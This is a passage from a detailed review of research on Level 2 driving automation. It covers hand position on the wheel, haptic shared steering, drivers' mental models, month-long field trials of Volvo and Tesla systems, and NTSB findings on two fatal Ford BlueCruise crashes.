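If holding the wheel made no difference, chance would produce a split as uneven as 10 and 2 only about once in 200 experiments. The two groups were distracted for almost the same share of the time, so the benefit did not come from watching the road more. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel reminds drivers that steering is their responsibility and prepares them to do it. Most of those who responded did steer rather than brake. Alternatively, some hands-off drivers may not have known what they were allowed to do. The researchers concede that confusion about the expected response may have held participants back.

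Holding the wheel made no difference when the motorcycle appeared, because experiencing one earlier failure had brought the hands-off group up to the level of the hands-on group. This fits the expectation account, but a real driver may go months without experiencing a failure. The counts also include any attempt to steer or brake, even one that came too late.

Four other groups tried the reverse arrangement, in which the student drove and the automation acted as a backup. An eye tracker monitored the student, and the automation steered and slowed the car only while the student was distracted. In two of these groups, the automation intervened only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

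Drivers with this backup were distracted 54% of the time, about the same as manual drivers (53%) and much less than supervising drivers (75%). They failed to notice an obstacle or did not try to avoid it in 3 of 102 encounters, whereas supervising drivers did not respond in 16 of 52. In another five encounters, the researchers could not tell whether the driver was aware of the obstacle.

Even so, drivers with the backup hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while manual drivers had no collisions in 24 encounters. In 19 of the collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Another 18 resulted from malfunctions. A programming error also made the automation keep control for four seconds after the driver looked back at the road, twice as long as planned. This version of the backup was not safe, although it kept drivers more attentive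 than supervision did.

In two of the backup groups, the researchers hid the automation from the drivers, reasoning that people cannot rely too much on something they don't know about. Hiding it made no measurable difference to distraction in such short drives. It also deliberately removes mode awareness, so a driver who has to struggle for control has no way of knowing why.

### Steering errors with hands off the wheel

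Besides ignoring an obstacle, the car can fail by steering wrongly. Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW studied this failure in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. They had 20 people drive hands-free on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, at around 105 to 110 km/h. A safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the shoulder, first with an urgent warning and later without one.

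All the drivers steered back into the lane. The 18 with usable video put their hands on the wheel and began to steer between 0.42 and 1.44 seconds after the drift began, and were faster when they got a warning. Several let one wheel cross the lane marking, and some steered so sharply that the safety driver helped steady the car.

In interviews afterwards, 8 of the 18 said the system was responsible for driving. Four thought they did not have to watch the road all the time, and four believed the car would always warn them early. Seven of the eight who held the system responsible had never used partial automation before. Despite these misunderstandings, all of them had corrected the drift.

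The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and there was little traffic nearby. The study also had no hands-on group, so it cannot show whether drivers holding the wheel would have done better.

fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) compares the two more broadly. fka, an engineering company in Aachen, carried out the project with two German universities for the VDA, the German carmakers' association. It combined a literature review with existing field data, a road trial around Munich, four simulator experiments and a survey of users. Hands-free drivers watched the road as much as hands-on drivers or more, and took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. They were also no more confused about modes, as long as they had received information about their role beforehand.

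According to the literature review, drivers need about 0.3 seconds to move their hands back to the wheel. At 110 km/h, a car travels 9 metres in that time. If it is drifting sideways at half a metre per second, it moves 15 centimetres closer to the edge of the lane. That could matter beside a barrier, but 0.3 seconds is short compared with the delay when a driver is looking elsewhere or waiting for the car to act.

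However, the project does not isolate the effect of keeping hands on the wheel. Its hands-free systems monitored the driver's gaze, while its hands-on systems monitored the position of the hands. A camera that makes drivers look at the road could therefore conceal a disadvantage of letting go. The literature review suggests such a disadvantage, because without driver monitoring, people using hands-free systems looked at the road less and took slightly longer to respond to a request to intervene than people using hands-on systems. fka makes a good case that a camera can compensate for letting go of the wheel, but does not rule out that holding the wheel also helps in a car with a camera. The VDA's members also had a commercial interest in the result, since Germany did not yet permit hands-free Level 2 driving.

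### Hands follow expectations

Drivers' beliefs affect what they do with their hands, which further complicates comparisons outside the laboratory. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) showed this effect in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a study of 96 drivers at Virginia Tech. They told some drivers that the car's lane centering would handle most curves and others that it might have difficulty with them. They also varied how well the system worked, so the description was wrong for some drivers.

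On public roads, drivers who had heard the favourable description had about three times the odds of driving mostly with their hands off the wheel, regardless of how well the system worked. If researchers simply compared the crash rates of people who hold the wheel and people who don't, they would partly be comparing cautious drivers with trusting ones.

A hand on the wheel also doesn't mean that the driver is watching the road. On a test track, the same drivers were more likely to hold the wheel while texting or watching a video than when they had nothing else to do. They may have been trying to compensate for looking away. A car that checked only for hands on the wheel would have rated them as more engaged when they were paying less attention to the road.

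Midway through each driver's track session, either the safety driver unexpectedly steered the car over the right-hand lane marking, or the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal a slower one. Neither the description nor the system's real ability measurably affected how long the situation took to resolve. In 13 cases, the driver had not reacted after six seconds, so the experimenter stepped in.

Several drivers watched the slower vehicle without braking and later said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". They behaved much like the Volvo drivers who crashed, but here adaptive cruise control was able to slow the car. The researchers counted the situation as resolved once the car had slowed, so their measure partly reflects the car's response rather than the driver's. After the surprise, drivers held the wheel more and looked at the road more, but their stated trust did not fall significantly.

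### Why the results differ

The type of failure explains part of the disagreement. When the automation fails to respond to an obstacle, the car keeps moving as before and a hand on the wheel feels nothing unusual, so the driver has to notice that the car isn't reacting. When the car drifts out of its lane, the driver can see and feel that something is wrong, whatever they believe about the system.

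A hand on the wheel can also help correct the car's steering errors through fast reflexes, which Abbink counts as an advantage of shared control. Engström and colleagues discuss one such reflex as a problem because it makes drivers resist a correct emergency swerve, but the same reflex is useful when the car steers wrongly. In a study by Llaneras and colleagues, drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road had to put their hands back on the wheel, which led to more successful responses when the car drifted out of its lane without alerting them. Pipkorn and colleagues cite this result and limit their own conclusion to stationary objects ahead.

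The Volvo and Delft experiments both used stationary obstacles, so the type of failure cannot explain why their results disagree, but the drivers' other tasks differed. The Volvo drivers only had to supervise, and reminders kept their eyes on the road. They saw the object in time to respond but waited. The Delft students spent about three quarters of the drive looking away, so they had to notice the tree, remember that they were driving and respond, all within five seconds. A hand on the wheel could plausibly help with the last two steps.

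The time spent supervising may matter too. The Delft students had watched the automation for one minute before it failed, and the Volvo drivers had watched it for thirty minutes. Holding the wheel may remind people of their responsibility at first, then lose its effect as the car keeps steering correctly without them. Testing this would require varying both hand position and driving time in the same experiment, which none of these studies did.

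### Resting hands and active steering

Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakably clear that the system needs an active driver to lead and share control. De Winter could endorse the first option and Abbink the second. But requiring drivers to hold the wheel is a much weaker measure than the continuous shared steering Abbink proposes.

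The two-spring model shows how much weaker. Suppose that the automation holds the wheel stiffly, at 1.8 Nm per degree, while the driver's relaxed arms add only 0.02. If their targets are 10° apart, the pull between them is

1.8 × 0.02 / (1.8 + 0.02) × 10 ≈ 0.2 Nm

In the tar example, where the automation was softer and the driver's grip firmer, the same disagreement produced 1.5 Nm of torque. A driver whose hands are only resting on the wheel barely feels the disagreement and has almost no influence on where the car goes.

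The two drivers also get different practice. A driver who shares the steering is constantly predicting where the car will go, noticing small errors and correcting them. Engström and colleagues call this active inference. A driver whose hands follow a wheel that turns by itself can only watch and update their predictions, much like a passenger. Pipkorn and colleagues think that drivers probably have to apply some minimum torque to stay in the loop. They also suggest that people would steer more, and trust the system less, if it kept to the lane less precisely, but they tested neither idea.

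The Volvo result is therefore not evidence against shared steering, but it does show a hazard that steering forces may not help with. Until the lead car swerved, a driver and a shared controller would both have steered straight down the lane, so the driver would have felt no pull indicating that the controller had not detected the object. The driver would have felt a force only after starting to steer around the object, and that force would have resisted the maneuver.

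If shared steering did prevent such crashes, it would probably be because drivers who have been steering for half an hour don't expect the car to steer around an obstacle for them. They might still expect it to brake, since adaptive cruise control would have been slowing the car for them, and forces at the steering wheel carry no information about braking. None of these experiments included a group that shared the steering continuously, so they cannot show whether such drivers would act themselves or wait for the car to brake.

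## Do steering forces teach the driver what the automation can do?

Abbink expects that drivers who repeatedly feel the car pull towards motorway exits will learn that its lane centering handles exits badly. A direct test would give two groups of drivers the same controller. One group would feel its steering as a force on the wheel and steer along with it, while the other would supervise it as it steered by itself. The controller would repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, for example wherever the right-hand lane marking disappears. Shortly before some of these places and some ordinary stretches of road, the researchers would ask each driver what the car was about to do.

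Both groups need the same controller, because otherwise one group might simply have better automation to learn about. If the controller failed only once, at the end of the drive, drivers would have no chance to use what they had learned. Drivers have to be asked to predict trouble before a failure, because after a crash they might make excuses. Asking about ordinary stretches as well as exits separates knowledge from general distrust. With ten of each, a driver who always predicts trouble, or never does, gets only half the answers right.

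A third group could rest their hands on a wheel that turned by itself, which would show whether any benefit came from the guiding forces or just from touching the wheel. All three groups could then watch video clips, with no wheel to hold, and predict what the car would do. Drivers who had been recovering by reflex would do no better than chance.

### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions, and few come close. De Winter and colleagues cite one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from Level 3 automation and another of 189 studies on takeover warnings, but they found only a few studies that compared shared and traded control directly. Petermeijer finds it plausible that shared steering keeps drivers engaged, but sees little evidence for it. He warns that after long use, drivers might keep their hands on the wheel without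 paying attention.

The simulator experiment by George and colleagues, in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist, comes closest. Both forms of control used the same simple controller. With traded control, a driver who applied more than 0.2 Nm got full control, and the controller gradually resumed steering once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. Each driver completed four trials with each form, in random order, and the automation failed silently in every trial. Afterwards, the driver rated from 1 to 10 whether they had sufficiently understood the automated vehicle's behaviour.

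The experiment therefore had a common controller and repeated failures, but it relied on self-ratings. A driver with a simple but wrong explanation for the failures could honestly give a ten. The researchers also varied the motorcyclist's position to prevent learning effects, so drivers could not predict where the next failure would happen. Drivers might have noticed that the failures always involved a motorcycle, but the car also passed a second motorcycle safely in each trial. Because every driver used both forms of control, anything they learned with one could carry over to the other.

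The clearest result was that drivers felt less understood by the car the more their torque conflicted with the automation's. In their comments, drivers said that resistance at the wheel reduced their sense of control, while subtle guidance that matched their intentions increased it. The steering forces clearly influenced what drivers thought of the automation, but this doesn't show that their beliefs about it became more accurate.

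Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) compared traded and shared control in a real car on a test track, again using the same controller for both. According to de Winter and colleagues, who cited the study before its publication, the controller steered closer to a parked car than the drivers liked. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they could correct the path without switching the automation off, but they felt the wheel push back. They preferred shared control.

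This situation suits Abbink's argument well because drivers could feel the disagreement. But a driver can prefer shared control without being better able to predict whether the car will pass the next parked car at a safe distance. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022), which compared shared control with conventional Level 2 functions, has the same problem. Drivers rated shared control higher for usability, usefulness and satisfaction, but these ratings don't measure what drivers knew about its limits.

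Preferences matter indirectly, because a driver who finds a system annoying may switch it off and stop learning about it. One of the Tesla drivers did this after a needless collision warning.

### Owners who are ready to steer but wrong about the car

*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025), the largest study on this subject, surveyed 1,260 US owners who regularly used partial automation. Half had systems with cooperative steering, Ford's BlueCruise or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which kept lane centering on while the driver steered within the lane. The other half had Tesla's Autopilot or GM's Super Cruise, where steering interrupted lane centering. Tesla drivers then had to switch Autopilot back on, while Super Cruise could resume by itself, but only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane.

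The owners watched a video of a car moving gently from one side of its lane to the other, then said how their own system would respond if they moved their car the same way. In all four groups, most said it would stay on, and only a small minority said it would switch off completely. Most Tesla and GM owners therefore had the same false belief as Ana, who expected the car to keep steering after she overrode it.

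These owners were experienced with their systems. The Tesla owners had owned their cars for an average of 21 months, and 74% of them used Autopilot on every or almost every drive. Mueller and colleagues found no sign that experience helped people recognise how their system responds to steering. This counts somewhat against the idea that drivers learn a system's rules from the feel of the wheel, although owners who seldom steer while the automation is on would have had few chances to learn this rule.

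Ford owners were right somewhat more often than the others, but the answers were similar in all four groups. Most Ford and Nissan owners were probably right because their cars happen to work the way people assume, not because they had learned the rule from the wheel. If most drivers already expect lane centering to stay on, carmakers can make this part of their mental model accurate by building it that way, without teaching them anything.

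The survey also showed owners videos of three situations and asked them to imagine using their system in each. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, they were about to pass a pickup truck towing a trailer right next to their lane. In the third, the pickup and trailer had just been weaving. The table shows the percentage who said they would have no hands on the wheel.

| Owners | Lane centering when the driver steers | Hands-free use allowed | Empty road | Steady pickup | Weaving pickup |
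|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Switches off | No | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| GM | Stops until the car is back in the middle | On some roads | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Ford | Stays on | On some roads | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Nissan | Stays on | No | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Mueller and colleagues adjusted for how often people usually drove hands-free and calculated that owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. They found no clear difference on the empty road.

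Mueller calls this an implicit influence, because it appeared whatever owners believed about their system. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), she suggests that drivers become less willing to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time. This could happen without an accurate mental model of the system. A driver who keeps losing the assistance may gradually steer less often and still answer a survey question about the system wrongly. A driver whose assistance stays on may keep steering out of habit, without knowing why. That habit could help them correct a drift, but they wouldn't learn from it whether the car will brake for a broken-down van.

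### How much the survey can show

The 40% and 48% reductions amount to a difference of only about four or five owners in every hundred. Beside the steady pickup, about 9% of Tesla and GM owners would have had no hands on the wheel, compared with 5.5% of Ford and Nissan owners. Beside the weaving pickup, the figures were 10% and 5%. The estimates are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 9% to 61% for the 40% reduction and 22% to 67% for the 48% reduction.

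People were also describing what they would do, just after watching a video that made the danger obvious. A real driver may not notice the pickup in time to reach for the wheel. About 30% of each group said they drove hands-free most or all of the time, far more than said they would in any of the three situations.

People also choose their cars, and with only two brands on each side, any other difference between the brands or their buyers could look like an effect of cooperative steering. The hands-on-wheel result holds up fairly well against this objection. Among owners of systems that allow hands-free driving, Ford owners did better than GM owners beside the pickup, and among owners of systems that require hands on the wheel, Nissan owners did better than Tesla owners.

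The results on steering are less convincing. After adjusting for what people would do without the automation, Mueller and colleagues found that owners of cooperative systems were 26% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane beside the steady pickup, and 29% more likely beside the weaving one. But the two cooperative brands, Nissan and Ford, had different results. For the steady pickup, the share of Nissan owners who would steer to one side fell from 56% when driving manually to 37% with the automation on. This 19-point fall was the same as for Tesla owners (from 46% to 27%) and slightly more than for GM owners (from 50% to 33%). Only Ford owners were about as willing to steer with the automation on (39%) as without it (40%). The comparison is rough because the questions offered slightly different answers for manual driving, but if cooperative steering were the main reason,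 Nissan owners should have shown the same pattern as Ford owners.

The survey did not examine the forces that drivers feel. Some systems meet the minimum definition of cooperative steering because they stay on while the driver steers, but they resist so strongly that owners complain of having to fight them. The survey is therefore evidence only about what happens when assistance stays on, which is one part of haptic shared control.

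### What drivers cannot tell from a force

De Winter's objection about mode awareness was that a driver who steers the same way as the automation cannot feel whether it is on. Good automation steers like a good driver most of the time, so this is normal on an ordinary road.

A status light solves part of the problem and is compatible with Abbink's proposal. The driver can also test the system by nudging the wheel. With the stiffnesses from the tar example, aiming 5° away from the automation's target produces a pull of 0.75 Nm if the automation is on, and none if it is off. But the test helps only a driver who already suspects that the automation may be off. Ana did not suspect this, so she would have had no reason to nudge the wheel before the bend.

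Even a strong force carries little information. A pull to the left could mean that the automation has detected an obstacle on the right, that it is returning the car to the middle of the lane, or that it has mistaken a track of tar for a lane marking. Vreugdenhil (2019) argues in *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* that this ambiguity makes it hard for drivers to develop a correct mental model of the controller from forces alone.

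Vreugdenhil, then a master's student at Delft, tried adding a visual display to the guiding forces. The display drew curved lines on the road to show where the car was heading and how sharply it could turn. A line turned red if following it would soon take the car off the road. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at about 85 km/h while boxes appeared in their lane, either 1.85 or 3.7 seconds ahead. They drove with no support, with the forces alone, with the display alone, and with both.

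Forces mainly helped with urgent obstacles, where drivers responded slightly sooner than without forces. The display was more useful on straight roads without obstacles, where it reduced the rate of steering corrections by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 1.4 for forces alone. When drivers had both, they and the controller did about 4% less work against each other for urgent obstacles, and 8% less for the others, than with forces alone. They spent slightly more of the time pushing in opposite directions, but evidently pushed less hard.

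These results show that a display can complement guiding forces, but they don't test the argument about mental models. Vreugdenhil measured steering and acceptance, not what drivers knew about the controller. The display showed the limits of the car and the road but deliberately left out the automation's. The controller also never failed, so drivers couldn't learn its limits from failures. Vreugdenhil did notice that drivers with the display were more inclined to leave the path the forces suggested, and expected this to help if the guidance were wrong.

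A second Delft project came closer to showing drivers what the automation intended. In *The Effect of Complementing Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback on Driving*, Labrujere, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020) projected the controller's intended path onto the road during overtaking, and in another version added the boundaries within which the car could manoeuvre. A driver who sees that path run into a parked car knows more than one who only feels a tug on the wheel. But the researchers wanted drivers to accept and follow the guidance more readily. To give drivers an accurate mental model, a display would also have to help them see when not to follow the guidance.

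### When the wheel pushes back

In Vreugdenhil's experiment, drivers with guiding forces pushed against the controller 49% of the time around urgent obstacles and 37% of the time around the others. The controller never failed, but it followed a fixed path, based on recordings of manual driving, that did not suit everyone. It also reacted faster than people could, so their combined effort sometimes produced too much steering, which the driver then had to correct.

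A steering force that opposes the driver is therefore a poor sign that the automation has made a mistake. Suppose that in a week of commuting, a driver feels 40 noticeable pulls, 38 because the driver prefers a slightly different path and two because the automation is wrong. A driver who treats every pull as a fault will think the system is much worse than it is, but learning to ignore the pulls means also ignoring the two caused by mistakes.

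Evidence on trust suggests that the first reaction is common. De Winter and colleagues cite a study by Kidd and colleagues in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control or warning systems. Discomfort is one explanation. In an older study, drivers found the counterforce from a gas pedal uncomfortable. Deylen's *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* lists needing high torque to override the steering as one sign of a poor user experience, based on research by ANCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Australia and New Zealand.

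Abbink answers that the automation can learn from the driver. When the driver corrects a force, the controller can update its path to avoid repeating the conflict. If these updates removed 36 of the 38 harmless pulls in the example, half of the remaining four would indicate a mistake, and the driver would have good reason to pay attention to them. De Winter objects that no system can predict a driver's intentions perfectly. That is true, but the argument only requires pulls to be rare enough, and to indicate a mistake often enough, to be worth noticing.

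A more serious problem is that the controller would have to distinguish the driver's preferences from its own mistakes. If it adopted every correction, it might stop pulling towards the exits on the driver's usual route while still pulling towards exits elsewhere. The driver would lose the repeated experience that Abbink expects them to learn from, and might wrongly conclude that the car can handle exits.

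Carmakers can also reduce the annoyance by changing the force. Mueller and colleagues describe systems that resist strongly when the driver first turns the wheel, then quickly give way. This makes it easier to take over, especially after driving hands-free. However, like variable stiffness, it also makes the size of a disagreement harder to judge from the force, so drivers may learn less from the wheel.

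### Whether guidance gets in the way of learning

Researchers on motor skills call De Winter's objection that guidance may hinder learning the guidance hypothesis. Physical guidance improves performance only while it lasts. The usual explanation is that learners come to rely on the guidance instead of noticing and correcting their own errors. For example, a child whose parent always holds the bicycle upright gets little practice at balancing.

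But haptic guidance does not always prevent learning. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which examines whether forces at the controls can teach advanced driving techniques, notes that haptic feedback has taught drivers longer-term skills, though only in fairly simple situations. Researchers have tried guiding the driver continuously, deliberately disturbing the steering so that the driver has to practise correcting it, and applying forces only when an error exceeds a threshold.

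Applying steering forces only beyond a threshold lets drivers make and correct small errors themselves, which should reduce their dependence on guidance. But most of the time drivers then get no information about the automation through the wheel, which is a drawback for Abbink's purpose. A designer may therefore have to choose between preserving the driver's steering skill and keeping the driver continuously informed.

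The guidance hypothesis predicts how well a person will steer once the guidance is gone, whereas a mental model of lane centering is an understanding of the guidance itself. A driver could become worse at steering through bends and still learn which bends the automation cannot manage. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to doubt that shared steering prevents deskilling, but it is little help in judging whether drivers learn the automation's limits.

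It could still matter indirectly, because a driver has to recognise a good path to notice that the automation is leaving it. Someone who learned to drive with guidance from the start might accept a poor path because they never had to find a better one. Researchers would need to follow new drivers for months or years to find out.

### Continuous feedback without forces

Drivers can receive continuous information about the automation without sharing the steering. Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee (2007) designed a display for adaptive cruise control that showed how the gap to the car ahead was changing and how close the system was to its limits. The display's shape changed continuously with time headway, time to collision and the difference in speed between the cars. In a simulator, drivers with this display were more likely to switch cruise control off before it reached its limits in traffic. They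 also braked faster and more consistently when the car needed more braking than the system could provide.

In 2019, Seppelt and Lee reported another simulator study of continuous feedback, which included sound, and again argued that such feedback supports drivers better than warnings that appear only when something goes wrong. They reasoned, much as Abbink did, that drivers who can follow the system's behaviour all the time see a limit approaching, instead of having to work out the situation after a warning, when little time remains.

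This supports the value of continuous feedback but weakens the case that the feedback has to be a force. A display can also cover braking, which forces at the steering wheel cannot. But a driver has to look at a display, and the French reliability display improved some drivers' knowledge of the limits without clearly improving how they drove. Seppelt and Lee's display showed the closing gap, a simple physical quantity that drivers could act on, which may be why it helped them brake. A haptic gas pedal presents the same kind of information through the foot. An experiment that compared such a pedal with a continuous display, using the same measurements and knowledge test, could show whether feeling the information adds anything.

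### What drivers learn from use

Any feedback has to work alongside what drivers learn by using a system. To study this learning, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2013) tracked the mental models, trust and acceptance of 51 people who drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control three times over six weeks. Before the first drive, one group read a correct description of the system, another read one that left out its problems, and a third read one that included problems the system did not have.

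As drivers used the system, the three groups' mental models became more alike and closer to the correct description. Drivers discovered limits they had not been told about and stopped believing in problems that never occurred. Failures damaged trust less when drivers expected them. Trust grew steadily among drivers who had known about the problems from the start, but fell among those whose description had omitted them.

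However, drivers also tended to forget real limits they had read about but never experienced. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) found the same tendency in an on-road study in which 15 people each drove with adaptive cruise control ten times. Most of the learning happened in about the first five drives and then levelled off. A direct test of steering forces would therefore need several drives per person, which is far more driving than the 14 minutes of test driving in the experiment by George and colleagues.

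These findings fit the Volvo crashes, where a warning beforehand did little to change what drivers expected after half an hour of faultless automation. They also suggest how steering forces might help. A supervising driver who glances away while the car drifts slightly at an exit may not notice the drift. A driver who is steering feels a tug, and so experiences more of the automation's small mistakes on the same road. If people remember the limits they experience, this driver should have a better mental model of the automation.

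In the IIHS survey, after months of regular use, most Tesla and GM owners had not learned how their lane centering responds to steering. To learn how the automation behaves, drivers have to notice an event and attribute it to the right cause. Steering forces can help drivers notice, but a driver who blames a tug on the wind or the road surface learns nothing about the automation.

Steering forces give the driver no experience of the limits of automatic braking. A driver who has read that the car might not brake for a stationary vehicle could share the steering with the automation for months without encountering one in the lane, and gradually forget the warning.

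## Does driver engagement last on public roads?

Few experiments on hand position or steering forces kept people in the car for much more than an hour. After a month of commuting, however, a driver has watched the automation handle the same roads many times, with no experimenter in the car. Researchers study this kind of use by lending volunteers cars fitted with cameras. Crash reports and statistics cover many more drivers but contain much less detail about what each driver was doing.

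### A month with Pilot Assist

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues followed ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, which requires hands on the wheel. After some training, the volunteers drove as they would in their own cars and used the automation when they liked.

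IIHS ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2020, it reported that after a month drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. IIHS then found errors in how the researchers had coded the videos. A correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) raises the two figures to more than 3 times and 17 times.

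According to the correction, both new figures compare the end of the month with the beginning, but this seems to be a mistake for the second figure. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed the same ten drivers again in *Rinse and repeat*. In the last two weeks, the odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

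These multiples look large because the behaviour was rare to begin with. Hands-off time rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of driving with Pilot Assist. For the last two weeks, the analysis covered only about one hour of Pilot Assist use across all ten drivers, so 6.2% is less than four minutes. The 95% interval around the 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88. Hands-off driving very probably increased, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

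Reagan and colleagues added two more groups, who drove the same cars after Volvo updated the software. The table compares the first two weeks with the last two, on motorway-type roads. "Other activities" include using a phone or the car's controls, eating and grooming.

| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Other activities, manual driving | Other activities, Pilot Assist | Both hands off, Pilot Assist |
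|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 → 1.0 | 12% → 17% | 6% → 19% | 0.5% → 6.2% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 → 0.6 | 13% → 10% | 7% → 25% | 0.1% → 0% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 → 7.9 | 15% → 19% | 32% → 34% | 1.5% → 2.0% |

Drivers in groups A and B were cautious at first and spent less time on other activities with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. By the second half of the month, they spent more time on them with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. Growing trust is the obvious explanation, but the change may be exaggerated because some drivers largely gave up the system after trying it, and those still using it at the end may have been more trusting from the start. Drivers in group C showed no such change because they were busy with other things about a third of the time from the beginning.

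Group B's drivers almost never let go of the wheel, and group C's had at least one hand on it about 98% of the time. A sensor that detected hands perfectly would have found almost nothing wrong with either group, yet in the last two weeks group B's drivers spent a quarter of their Pilot Assist time on other activities. Not all of these activities take the eyes off the road, since a driver can eat a sandwich while looking ahead.

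Group C also had the version of Pilot Assist closest to cooperative steering. According to Volvo, its updates let drivers steer more before lane centering became inactive and made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. These changes did not keep group C's attention on driving, but comparing the group with earlier ones is not a fair test of the design, because the researchers recruited people who drove more on motorways for group C and the group's training emphasised the system's benefits.

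The trial also partly supports Abbink's view that steering keeps drivers involved. In the first group, drivers using only adaptive cruise control, who still had to steer, were no more disengaged than manual drivers. Results from the later groups weaken this evidence. In the last two weeks, group B's odds of doing something else were twice as high with adaptive cruise control as in manual driving.

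### What drivers learn from reminders

A second trial examined how drivers respond to the reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. At the time, Autopilot used steering-wheel torque to estimate the driver's engagement. If the driver did not respond, its reminders escalated until the car slowed and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

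The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts in the study.

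Drivers had learned to respond to reminders in time, but not to stay engaged. In the seconds around an initial reminder, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. They also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. The researchers coded behaviour only during reminders and for ten seconds before and after, so the trial does not show whether drivers' behaviour changed as much between reminders.

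IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who sees this as ordinary learning. If a car accepts a small movement of the wheel as proof of attention, drivers will make that movement. Mueller and colleagues conclude from the same result that well-designed safeguards could lead to safer behaviour, because drivers adapt to them so readily.

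Within a month, these drivers had a fairly accurate mental model of the reminders, which came often, followed the same general pattern and had an obvious cause. Most limits of the automation have none of these properties. A driver may see hundreds of reminders before meeting one stationary vehicle in the lane. The drivers' grasp of the reminders supports Abbink's belief that frequent feedback can teach, but what drivers learn depends on what the feedback is about.

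### Two crashes with BlueCruise

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which the hazard was a stationary vehicle in the lane. Each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. This mode works only on mapped motorways, and a camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking.

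The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, for reasons investigators could not establish. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. A car ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda, but the Ford hit it at about 75 mph (120 km/h), and the Honda's driver died. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for some 12 seconds.

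Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a second Ford was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both cars. One was standing in the road and the other was getting out of a car.

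Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact in either crash. Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but never activated. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence. Ford told investigators that it did not expect this generation of sensors to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably at night and at high speed.

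Ford had also designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

Better automatic braking might have saved lives without help from the drivers. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires emergency braking to prevent a collision with a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and to at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph that starts braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph.

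### What the cameras missed

Ford's software treated drivers as distracted once they had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break. A glance at the road lasting 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked by turns at the central screen, where the car was showing directions to a charging station, and at the road:

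| Looking at | Screen | Road | Screen | Road | Screen | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but the software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB recommends that carmakers also count repeated short glances, as Euro NCAP does. Euro NCAP classifies drivers as distracted if they look away for a total of ten seconds within a thirty-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

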